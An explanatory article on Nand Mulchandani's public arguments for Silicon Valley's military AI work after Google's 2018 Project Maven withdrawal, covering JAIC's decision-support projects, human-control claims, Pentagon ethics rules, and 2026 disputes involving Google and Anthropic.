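# Nand Mulchandani on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley after Project Maven

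## Project Maven, Google's withdrawal and Mulchandani's move to the Pentagon

Nand Mulchandani is an American software entrepreneur who became the first chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office that the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI across the US military, and then of the Central Intelligence Agency. In public remarks since 2020, he has said that the technology industry supports defense work, that the Pentagon can answer the ethical objections that engineers raise, and that the government's own buying practices are a main obstacle. The background to these remarks is Google's decision in June 2018, made under pressure from its staff, not to renew its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage. Mulchandani had no part in that episode.

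### Maven and Google's part in it

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a memo setting up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Its first job was to develop AI that could sort through video from surveillance drones, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Air Force directed it, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it from day to day. Shanahan later told a Stanford class that analysts had been watching screens for twelve hours a shift and still could not get through the video, according to a 2020 write-up by Steve Blank, who co-taught the class.

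Project Maven used computer vision, software that learns from labeled pictures to identify objects in new ones. According to *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the Department of Defense's report of a 2017 conference, Cukor said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, mainly those that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

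Maven's early versions worked poorly. Katrina Manson, a reporter who published a history of the program in 2026, described one of the first deployments, in Somalia, to Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software processed each frame of video separately, so it would catch an object in one frame and miss it in the next. This made the markings on the screen flicker, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team then sent someone to work among them and adjust the display, and eventually an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Shanahan told the Stanford class that in Afghanistan the software failed to recognize women in full-length burkas because nobody had trained it on footage of them. The remedy was to retrain it with the new footage. Maven's first updates took four to five months, but some later ones took about two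 weeks.

Shanahan says the Pentagon went to commercial firms for this because the military's own laboratories did excellent research but had nothing ready to field. Advisers, including the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that contracts with commercial technology companies), pointed out that YouTube already handled video on a comparable scale. Cukor's first choice was Google. According to Manson, he tried the company's two best-known research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success, and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers.

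Google won work on Project Maven in September 2017, under an 18-month contract held through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played down the deal as worth $9 million, though the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

It is not entirely clear what Google supplied for the money. A company spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that Google was providing open-source programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its machine-learning toolkit, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is ...". According to Manson, Cukor hoped for much more. He wanted Google to write the vision algorithms themselves and to build a kind of "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which AI would place what the drones had found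 and attach other intelligence to it. The two accounts are compatible, since the spokesperson was describing a pilot and Manson was describing Cukor's ambition for it. But a company that expected $250 million a year presumably had more than the pilot in mind. Outsiders have little way to check how far the work got because, as Lawfare (2026) noted in a review of Manson's book, Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the controversy.

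### The protest and the end of the contract

Google's staff learned of Project Maven from an internal mailing list, and the public learned of it from the press in March 2018. Conger and Cameron reported that some employees were outraged that the company would help with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised serious questions about how people should develop and use machine learning. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, had already said the previous autumn that people in technology feared the military-industrial complex "using their stuff to kill people incorrectly".

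In April employees sent an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Shane and Wakabayashi reported in the New York Times, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, that it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) later put the figure at about 4,000. The signatories' demands, reprinted by South Asia Citizens Wire (2018), were that Google cancel Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

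Google said in its defense that people reviewed whatever the software flagged and that the use was non-offensive. This did not address the employees' argument that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", a line that the Software Ethics Casebook quotes. The employees could accept that the software only labeled images and still object to what the military would do with the labels, since better analysis of drone video could mean better targeting of drone strikes.

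Google also suggested that the protest rested on a misunderstanding. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, defended the deal at a staff meeting, and a spokesman said that most of the signatures dated from before the company had been able to explain itself, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, which excerpts the same New York Times report. But misunderstanding was probably not the main cause, because opposition continued after the explanation. About a dozen employees resigned in May, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter calling on Google to end the contract.

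Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Greene told the cloud staff on Friday, June 1, 2018, that Google would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Google did not break the contract off and planned to keep working for another nine months, although later writers often say that it pulled out of Maven, and "withdrawal" is a convenient word for the decision. Google also did not promise that day to refuse other military AI contracts.

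Later in June, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, as Nolan (2026) recalled in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. This partly met the employees' second demand but left the company free to do other work for the Pentagon. In October, Google dropped its bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Google withdrew because it was unsure the work would fit its principles and because it disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to a single bidder. It is hard to say how much ethical and commercial concerns each contributed to the decision.

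After Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, a Pentagon spokeswoman told Reuters that the department valued all its relationships with the companies involved, according to *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*, a Reuters report carried by Firstpost. The project continued without Google. Cukor telephoned Palantir, a data-analysis company he had dealt with since about 2009, and Palantir built the map interface he had wanted from Google. US forces have since used the resulting system in combat.

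### The JAIC and its first director

The JAIC (2020) dated its founding to June 2018, the same month as Greene's announcement. It got a director, Shanahan, in January 2019 and full funding that March. Shanahan told the Stanford class that it began with a memo telling him to set up a center with no people, no money and nowhere to house it. By the autumn of 2020 it had about 200 people, including contractors, in a department of some three million. Mulchandani told the same class that the center was building 32 products, in fields including warfighter health, predictive maintenance (working out when equipment will need repair), disaster relief and joint warfighting.

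An office that small could not write the military's AI by itself, and working with commercial companies was a key part of its strategy. So it needed the goodwill of the industry whose best-known protest had been against Maven, Shanahan's previous program. Breaking Defense wrote in *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020) that Shanahan's time on Maven and his decades in uniform had "created some static in Silicon Valley".

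That is a reporter's judgment, and the article names no company or engineer who refused to deal with him. But there was a reason for the distrust besides his being a military officer. Shanahan said that Maven "became the basis for what we did in the JAIC", and that he believed every mission in the department would benefit from AI, "from the back office to the battlefield". An engineer who had signed the letter of April 2018 could fairly conclude that the new center was meant to do across the department what Maven had done for drone video.

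### Mulchandani's career

Mulchandani came to the Pentagon from Silicon Valley. He began at Sun Microsystems, working on compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), and then spent more than two decades in business software and computer security. The Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, lists three companies he co-founded: Oblix, which Oracle bought; Determina, which VMware bought; and ScaleXtreme, which Citrix bought. Hoover includes a fourth, OpenDNS, among the firms where he held senior posts, but the CIA (2022) and a first-person speaker's profile for HumanX, a 2026 conference, count it among the companies he co-founded. Hoover's version matches Stanford GSB's *Nand Mulchandani* (2024), an interview in his business school's alumni pages, according to which he co-founded three start-ups and managed another.

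Mulchandani had spent his working life selling software to organizations and had never worked for the government. He took a management degree at Stanford in 2018 and then one in public administration at Harvard, with the idea of running for a seat in Congress, but the seat did not come open. A Harvard classmate from the Navy put him in touch with Shanahan, who was looking for a technologist to help build the JAIC. Mulchandani told the Stanford interviewer that he had never been to the Pentagon before he met Shanahan there, and that he had no security clearance and no idea what he was getting into.

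Mulchandani joined the JAIC in 2019 as chief technology officer. Shanahan later called this the most important hire he had made at the center. Mulchandani found the JAIC building products one at a time, which he compared to using a peashooter against a tank. He reorganized the colonels and Navy captains who ran its missions into something like a corporate sales team. Their job was to look for needs that recurred across the services, so that the center could build a product once and "sell" it to everyone. In most of what he has said since, he has treated the Pentagon's troubles with software as a business model problem.

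When Shanahan retired in June 2020, Mulchandani became acting director until the Senate could confirm another three-star officer. Much of what reporters quote from him dates from his few months in that post, including his July 2020 claim that the industry supported the JAIC's work. Breaking Defense thought his background made him better placed than Shanahan to sell that message. He returned to his role as chief technology officer that autumn, and the JAIC (2022) announced in March 2022 that he had handed over to a successor.

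The CIA named him its first chief technology officer the following month. He served from June 21, 2022 to June 21, 2025, and stayed on as an adviser, according to FedScoop's *Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA* (2025). Hoover then made him a visiting fellow for 2025–26, to work on subjects including faster innovation in defense technology.

Mulchandani also has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2025, Second Front Systems (2025) announced that he had joined its board of directors. The company's business is getting commercial software into government use, so it stands to gain if officials come to believe that the government should buy more of it, faster. Mulchandani was arguing along these lines at the JAIC years earlier, so his view cannot have come from the board seat, but the seat is a reason to treat his statements on the matter since then with some care.

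### The record of his remarks

Mulchandani has set out his views in press briefings, trade-press interviews, podcasts, conference talks and guest lectures. His one long written statement is the report *Software-Defined Warfare*, the only one of these sources in which he and his co-author, Shanahan, chose every word. The others vary in how closely they reproduce what he said.

DVIDS's *Acting Director of Artificial Intelligence Discusses DOD's AI Initiatives* (2020) provides the official video of Mulchandani's first Pentagon press conference, on July 8, 2020. Most readers will have encountered the briefing through articles such as the one in Breaking Defense, which places the reporter's own argument between fragments of his sentences, making it easy to credit him with a point the reporter made. The official accounts of his other appearances that summer are similar press reports with short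 quotations. Lopez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Requires Diverse Image Data*, covered an online industry conference on July 17, and the Department of Defense (2020) covered a second briefing on September 10, which he gave with the JAIC's chiefs of warfighting operations and of testing.

Blank's write-up of the autumn 2020 Stanford class reads like a first-person transcript, but Blank says he extracted and paraphrased the remarks. The full transcripts and video of the session are more reliable for exact wording. The 2024 alumni interview is in question-and-answer form and gives Mulchandani's answers at length. In it he calls himself "an unabashed technology and American maximalist", which is useful context for his comparisons of the United States with its rivals.

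Most of this material dates from his six years in office, when he was speaking for an employer. As acting director he spoke for a center that needed companies to sign contracts with it, so he was unlikely to tell reporters that companies were reluctant. At the CIA he could say less. "An occupational hazard is that we don't talk much about our work", he wrote on leaving. He has been freer to speak since June 2025, though he remained an adviser to the agency and joined Second Front's board within three months. The same jobs gave him a view of both government and the industry that few people have had. His testimony is probably most reliable on what he handled himself, such as the state of the Pentagon's software, and least reliable on the mood of an industry that his office was trying to recruit.

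## Whether technology companies and engineers came back

### The claim of July 2020

At his first Pentagon press conference, on July 8, 2020, Mulchandani said that the JAIC and the Defense Department had met with "overwhelming support and interest from tech industry". He also spoke of "commercial contracts and work going on" with all the major technology and AI companies, including Google. The quotations come from Breaking Defense because the official record on DVIDS is a 55-minute video without a transcript. The reporter supplied the subject of the remark about contracts, "[we]", in brackets, so it is not clear whether Mulchandani meant the JAIC's own contracts or the whole department's. The difference matters because the department buys something from nearly every large software company, whereas the JAIC was buying AI for military use.

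Most readers would take Mulchandani to be arguing that the large technology companies support defense work because they hold Pentagon contracts, and that Google's decision on Maven was an exception. He did not set out the argument in these steps, and the reporter drew the contrast with Maven. But in the reporter's paraphrase, Mulchandani went on to argue that technology firms should have no problem with the JAIC's move into battlefield AI, and that most of them had none.

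He did not list the contracts, but the premise that the large firms held them is probably true. In the spring of 2020, as VentureBeat noted, Amazon and Microsoft were still in court over the Pentagon cloud contract for which Google had dropped its bid. This suggests that both companies wanted the work. Maven also had commercial suppliers besides Google, including two smaller AI companies, Xnor and Clarifai.

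A contract shows that a company's executives are willing to sell, but not that the employees who build the product consent to its use. It is even weaker evidence that an engineer would leave the company to work for the government. Google held its Maven contract from September 2017 to March 2019, so if a contract showed support, Google supported Maven throughout the protest against it. Its executives were willing to sell in 2018, but thousands of employees objected and prevailed. Anyone who wanted to know in 2020 whether this could happen again needed to know what employees thought, which Mulchandani does not discuss in his reported remarks.

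The JAIC's way of buying technology made it even harder to judge whether employees consented. That spring it gave Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, a five-year contract worth up to $800 million for joint warfighting, its program of AI for combat operations. Mulchandani said the center was spending more on this program that year than on all its others combined. He told VentureBeat that Booz Allen's job was to help the JAIC find and assemble the best technology available, not to build all the AI itself. A software company's product could therefore reach a combat program through Booz Allen, much as Google's work had reached Maven through ECS Federal, and the engineers who wrote it might never know.

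### Google's Anthos contract

Google is the hard case for the claim, and it had signed a new Pentagon contract seven weeks before the press conference. On May 20, Google Cloud (2020) announced that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had chosen it to build a system for managing cloud services securely, to help defend against cyber threats. The system would use Anthos, Google's software for running applications on several companies' clouds from one console. The DIU could then run web services on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, watch network traffic in real time, control who could open which application and keep a full audit trail. Google did not disclose the price, but according to MeriTalk, press reports put it in the seven figures. That would be far less than Google had once expected from Maven.

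The announcement did not mention the JAIC or military AI. When VentureBeat asked Mulchandani that week whether the JAIC would use Anthos, he said the contract "came in from" the DIU, which had written it as a general-purpose arrangement open to customers across the department. The JAIC was then taking bids for its Joint Common Foundation, a shared cloud environment of data and tools for building military AI. He said the foundation would work with any of the major clouds, and he called it and Anthos "somewhat related" but separate. He did not present Anthos as work for the JAIC in May. He may have had another Google contract in mind by July, but Breaking Defense did not identify one.

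Anthos is good evidence that Google was willing to sell to the Pentagon openly. Google probably would not have issued a press release in which a vice president said he was "honored" to have the work if it had expected any military customer to set off another revolt. But Google had never promised to give up military customers. Its June 2018 pledge ruled out AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Its withdrawal from Maven may also have been incomplete. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated that the company would not renew the contract but appeared to hedge on cutting all ties with the project.

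The Anthos deal is not evidence that Google had come to accept military AI, because the company would have been just as likely to take a network security contract while keeping to the limits it had adopted under pressure from its staff. An engineer who had signed the 2018 letter could have worked on Anthos without a change of mind, at least if they did not count cyber defense as warfare technology.

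### Recruiting engineers into government

Mulchandani has talked a good deal about why he left industry. According to *Cyber Security Entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani takes Silicon Valley to the Pentagon* (Daniel, 2019), from the podcast Security Voices, he had successfully sold four companies and was sitting in traffic on the 101 freeway when he asked himself why he was doing this. He then moved his family into student housing at Stanford. In March 2023, he said on the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, that he had been tired after four companies and that start-ups had come to have "a rinse and repeat aspect".

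These reasons explain why Mulchandani left start-ups, but they could equally have led him into teaching or politics. They don't suggest that he ever had to overcome doubts about military work. Few engineers could have entered government the way he did. By his account, he and Shanahan settled on the JAIC job within about thirty minutes of meeting. William Burns, then director of the CIA, phoned him with an offer about ten minutes after their first conversation.

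On the podcast he also gave his view of why so few people in Silicon Valley thought of working for the government. He said that a founder worries about next week's payroll, and national security is an abstract idea thousands of miles away. For most of its history the Valley made chips and business software and sold them to whoever wanted them, while the government's own suppliers made tanks and aircraft. He compared the two industries to species that had evolved in different parts of the world. Their work started to overlap only when the Valley moved into phones and social media and began to affect the general population.

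This plausibly explains why engineers did not apply for government jobs, but it does not explain the Maven protest, because the Google employees who signed the letter had thought about military work and objected to it.

At the JAIC, Mulchandani introduced the job roles of a software company, though it is less clear how many people he hired from such companies. He told VentureBeat that after a reorganization in March 2020, the center was the only organization in the Pentagon with product managers. They gathered users' requirements, wrote the specification and worked with the engineers until the product was finished. Mulchandani also borrowed methods from venture capital to decide which projects to back. He admitted that this was "a little trickier" in the military, which had many people trained for military work rather than for building software.

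His example of the difficulty was Project Salus, a set of 40 models that predicted supply-chain trends during the pandemic for US Northern Command and the National Guard. The JAIC showed them a first version after seven or eight days, which puzzled them because it seemed "really, really half-baked". He had to explain that first versions normally look like that and that the team would improve it with their help. Salus went from idea to working prototype in two months, so the method could work with a military customer, and the product managers were there to make it routine.

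When Mulchandani publicly urged people to take up AI, he was addressing the department's existing staff. *Defense Department Official Says ‘Victory Garden’ Approach Could Aid AI Effort* (Lopez, 2020) reports that he opened a Pentagon AI symposium in September 2020 by recalling the "victory gardens" that Americans planted during the Second World War. He asked employees to consider whether their own work was rich in data and might benefit from automation or prediction. If so, he said, they should learn about AI, put their data in order, start a project and tell colleagues how it went. That month he also told reporters about the department's own AI community, which he described as "a community that is mobilizing to get things done" (Defense Department, *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning*, 2020).

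Mulchandani said on *The Langley Files* that spies traditionally work on a small scale and leave as little trace as possible, whereas a Silicon Valley company is all about "scale, scale, scale". His new office at the CIA was divided into some 400 small rooms full of safes and paper, and he had nearly all of them torn out. His staff then sat in the open and held many of their meetings there, which he said "freaks some people out". On the Metis Strategy podcast *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security* (2024), he conceded that the agency had "culturally" not engaged with the technology industry as deeply as it needed to.

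Mulchandani makes few direct appeals to engineers outside government. The closest he comes on the podcast *The Langley Files* is saying that anyone who gets the chance to work at the CIA, in any capacity, is "behind the curtain" and does things that nobody else gets to do. The 2024 description of his episode of another podcast, *Defense Tech Underground*, lists "why the US needs more technologists in government" among its subjects. When he left the JAIC, he told FedScoop, in *Nand Mulchandani steps down as Joint Artificial Intelligence Center CTO*, that given the state of the world he did not "want to be sitting this one out", but he was speaking of his own plans. He offers engineers influence on a global scale and unusually interesting work. This might well attract an engineer who had never considered government, but it would do little to persuade one who thought the work was wrong.

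There is little evidence that others followed Mulchandani. His successor at the JAIC, William Streilein, came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which has long done research for the military. In June 2025, five years after reporting overwhelming support, Mulchandani left the CIA and described himself to FedScoop as "one of the few senior leaders in Washington from Silicon Valley". His remark covers only senior posts, and the number of engineers who joined at lower levels would be a better measure.

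### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google has become much more willing to do military work since 2020. In February 2025 it removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles. In January 2026 Tom Lue, a vice president, told a meeting of Google DeepMind, its AI division, that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot, citing Business Insider. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, was reportedly comfortable with this and thought it reasonable to help elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

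That spring Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". This went well beyond the Maven pilot, which Google said had used only unclassified data. Under the agreement, the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

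After word of the deal got out, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter protesting it, and the number of signatures later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called it "shameful". Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. As of May 4, 2026, when Nolan's article appeared, the letter had not changed the company's position. That was only about a week after the first reports of the deal, and in 2018 management had taken about two months to give in after the employees' letter. But in 2026 it was defending a position it had been moving toward for more than a year.

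The 2018 petition drew more than 4,600 signatures by TechSpot's count, more than the recent letter. Some of Google's staff have surely come to accept military work, but the people Nolan interviewed gave other reasons for the smaller number. One of them, Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. She also said that after Maven the company closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which is how staff had first learned of the project. A DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity said that many colleagues did not know about the new agreement because Google had never clearly announced it, and that some had not heard of the letter either. People who do not know about a contract can neither consent to it nor sign a petition against it, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to what the staff think.

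Protest still has some effect at other companies. After OpenAI signed a similar agreement, some employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Mulchandani's 2020 claim about companies' willingness to sell to the Pentagon looks much stronger now than when he made it. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted terms like Google's, and among the leading AI developers only Anthropic refused, in a dispute over limits on use. But he was early in counting Google, without qualification, as a supporter of the JAIC's work, because the company's pledge against weapons work stood for more than four years after he spoke. The events of 2026 also do not show that employees agree with their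 companies. Google's management gave way to its staff in 2018 but overrode them in 2026, which it would not have needed to do if they had changed their minds.

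## Mulchandani's answer to ethical objections

Google's management overrode its staff in 2026 without answering their objections. In 2020 Mulchandani did try to answer such objections. He did not set out the case in one place, but his remarks to reporters between May and September of that year fit together roughly like this:

1. Most military AI in the near term is decision support, software that sorts information or suggests options and leaves the decision to a person.
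2. A person stays in control. Many of the JAIC's products would go into weapons systems, but none was then going to be an autonomous weapon.
3. US rules bind the work.
4. China and Russia do not take the same precautions.

If all this is true, an engineer who fears killer robots has little reason to refuse the work. But many of the people who signed the Google letter in 2018 feared instead that their software would help the military choose whom to attack.

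### Decision support and the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant

Mulchandani told VentureBeat that people who think about AI go "to killer robots and Terminator immediately", but that the biggest short-term change would come in decision support. He thought the military could deploy this kind of software easily and without the ethical issues that other uses raised. That September, the Department of Defense quoted its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, as saying that the JAIC's combat work was initially focused on decision support tools for front-line commanders.

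The JAIC's best example was the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which it was developing with an Army program office and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. Fire support is the artillery and air strikes that troops call in. Command posts already used computers to coordinate these calls, but people did most of the work by reading messages. Mulchandani said anyone looking over an operator's shoulder would see "10 to 15 different chat windows all moving at the same time", according to Breaking Defense. The assistant would use natural language processing, software that extracts information from ordinary writing, to condense these messages, put them into a structured form and highlight the most important ones. The operator would then read the result and decide what to do.

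Mulchandani said there was "nothing magic" about this, because the JAIC was applying AI to processes the military already had. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a machine deciding to fire, but choosing what to highlight is also a judgment. Suppose one of the fifteen chats contains a warning that civilians have moved into a building near the target. If the software leaves the warning out of its summary, the operator may approve a strike they would otherwise have stopped. A tired officer skimming fifteen windows could miss the same message, so the software might well make such mistakes rarer. Only testing could show whether it does, and Mulchandani's reported remarks include no error rates.

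Mulchandani told VentureBeat that AI's power lies in "non-obvious" results, such as programs that play the board game Go in ways no human would. He wanted to bring this to joint warfighting. An operator can check a summary against the original messages, but a suggestion that no person would have thought of is much harder to check. Human approval therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as AI produces more of the results he hoped for.

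The JAIC's work also went beyond decision support. Mulchandani told VentureBeat that it hired Booz Allen Hamilton partly for its skill in fitting AI models to different kinds of hardware, including drones. In Blank's paraphrase of the Stanford class, Mulchandani said the center was working on autonomy for close combat and on connecting the military's systems end to end, including those for targeting and fires. His claim that decision support would come first could still be true, but an engineer would want to know which kind of project their code was going into.

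### The contrast with Maven

Breaking Defense described a "crucial difference" between the fire support assistant and Project Maven. Maven relied on object recognition, which Mulchandani said was still not ready for large-scale use. The assistant used language processing, which had advanced quickly, partly because online advertisers had invested in it. This contrast is at least as much the reporter's as Mulchandani's. It is mainly about which technology worked better, so it would reassure an engineer who worried that Maven's software would mistake civilians for fighters.

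The two projects may also differ morally, though neither of them drew this distinction. Maven's software could flag a person whom no analyst had noticed, whereas a call for artillery normally begins with a soldier who has already found a target. Someone who objects to software proposing targets, but not to helping troops under fire, could consistently work on the assistant and refuse to work on Maven.

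The difference does not resolve the objection of people who oppose any help with selecting targets. Breaking Defense acknowledged that such AI can help commanders pick targets for lethal strikes, and that this was part of what had upset people at Google. The 2018 letter asked the company never to build warfare technology, which clearly includes software for coordinating artillery. The only real reply to these objectors is to defend the strikes themselves, for instance by arguing that better information spares civilians. Mulchandani came closest to this when he said that AI could make existing systems more accurate.

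### Human control

At the July press conference, a reporter mentioned Shanahan's recent remark that the military would soon test a "lethal" AI for the first time. Mulchandani replied that much of what the JAIC built would end up in weapons, but that "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapons systems". He said the center's flagship combat product would have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a given action before the system can complete it.

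In September, Mulchandani told reporters that no lethal autonomous weapons were in the field but that the department was researching autonomy, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s JAIC Says It’s Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits* (2020). He did not promise that none would be fielded later, and he saw "no question" that autonomous capabilities belonged in real-world operations.

At the same briefing, Col. Brad Boyd, who directed the joint warfighting program, described Smart Sensor, a project on which the JAIC was working closely with the Air Force and Maven. The project involved a pod for the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that depends on a link to a ground station. If the link broke, the pod would let the drone keep watching its targets until contact was restored. Boyd called this "autonomous tracking of whatever you want in the battlefield, theoretically". He did not say that the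 drone would fire by itself. His statement and Mulchandani's could therefore both be true if the drone tracked targets alone but a person approved every shot.

The risk of losing contact with a weapon also gives armies a reason to make it more autonomous. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with the defense scholar Michael Horowitz, describes Ukrainian weapons that can still hit a target after jamming cuts the connection in the last kilometer.

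Maven's later use is a better test of both claims. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said that people checked the AI's output at every step. Later reports of AI in combat don't name Maven. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The Pentagon used Claude through a contract with Palantir, which also built Maven's interface, but this doesn't establish that the operation used Maven. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the military confirmed using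 "advanced AI tools" in the Iran war and said that humans made the final decisions.

The military says people still make the final decisions, as Mulchandani said they would. But decision support now includes finding targets for air strikes, which many of the Google employees feared in 2018.

### The Pentagon's rules

Mulchandani said that the JAIC worked within the department's existing laws and policies, and he pointed to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires an appropriate level of human control and an elaborate review of automated systems that might kill people. It does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does, and it does not cover autonomous systems unrelated to weapons.

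The directive may not have affected much of the work Mulchandani was defending. Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, told reporters that "should we start approaching 3000.09", the center had people who would speak up. This suggests she thought the directive did not yet apply to its projects.

The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, apply more widely. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Roughly, people must answer for how they use a system, try to avoid unintended bias, understand how it works, test it for a defined purpose and be able to switch it off. The principles were not legally binding, but the JAIC was already writing them into contracts, including Booz Allen's. That contract was worth up to $800 million, several times the center's annual budget, so the clause could have covered a lot of work.

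A contract can require a supplier to follow a principle that is not law. If Booz Allen delivered a system that nobody could switch off, the government could presumably insist on a repair. But the government decides whether to enforce that requirement. A programmer who believed that the military was misusing a finished system would have no obvious way to hold the Pentagon to its own principles.

The JAIC had other safeguards, including an ethics team led by a professional ethicist. Mulchandani also said the center was not investing in facial recognition and the department could not use surveillance data on US citizens. These were substantial commitments for a small office, but most were policies that later officials could change.

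In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the heading above this instruction, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon could still follow its own principles while refusing a supplier's. But the department, which in 2020 had used contracts to add ethical requirements that the law did not impose, was now using them to remove suppliers' restrictions that went beyond the law. An engineer who took the job in 2020 because of the ethical rules would have had good reason to ask how long they would last.

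### China and Russia

Mulchandani drew comparisons with rival powers. In July 2020 he said that China led the world in facial recognition for universal surveillance and in text analysis for censorship, and that "we simply don't invest" in such systems. In September he said that countries like China and Russia were exporting autonomous weapons "without policies and controls in place". Nextgov's report gives no examples of these exports.

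Even if he was right about both countries, the comparison does not show that the US work is acceptable. People who think it wrong to help select targets will not change their minds because someone else does it with fewer checks. The comparison does help answer a narrower objection, that American engineers who take part will start a race to the bottom, since it implies the race had already begun without them. But the comparison also gives the Pentagon a motive to relax its rules if it comes to believe they are slowing it down.

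In 2020 Mulchandani presented the department's work with allied militaries as a "stark contrast" to China and Russia. That contrast has become less clear at the diplomatic level. In February 2026 the United States, China and Russia all declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Declining to sign is weak evidence of how a country behaves, because a government can reject an international text and still have strict rules at home.

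### Chris Lynch's argument for taking part

Students in the Stanford class in autumn 2020 also heard a different case for military work from Chris Lynch. He had founded the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of software engineers, and then become chief executive of Rebellion Defense, a company that sold AI to the Defense Department. Blank's write-up does not attribute Lynch's argument to Mulchandani.

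Lynch argued that somebody will build military AI whether or not the best engineers take part. Whoever takes the lead in building it will decide how it is used, and their choices will become the accepted ethics, even if they are countries with other values. So engineers who care about limits on its use should "show up", because otherwise they "don't get to play a part in the discussion".

Mulchandani asked engineers to trust the Pentagon's rules, whereas Lynch offered them the chance to help write the rules. Lynch's offer should appeal more to someone who distrusts the department, but it is doubtful that building a system lets engineers decide how it is used. The programmers of a fire support assistant influence which messages it highlights, but they do not choose what the artillery shells. Refusing to work on a system can also bring influence. The Google employees who objected to Maven won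 a company pledge on weapons that lasted until 2025. Lynch also had an interest in persuading engineers, since he, like Mulchandani, needed to recruit them.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic did work with the military. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the California court's order, its terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

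In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which resembles Mulchandani's 2020 judgment that object recognition was not ready for use at scale. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". If that is right, the military could obey every rule and still do something an engineer would have good reason not to help with.

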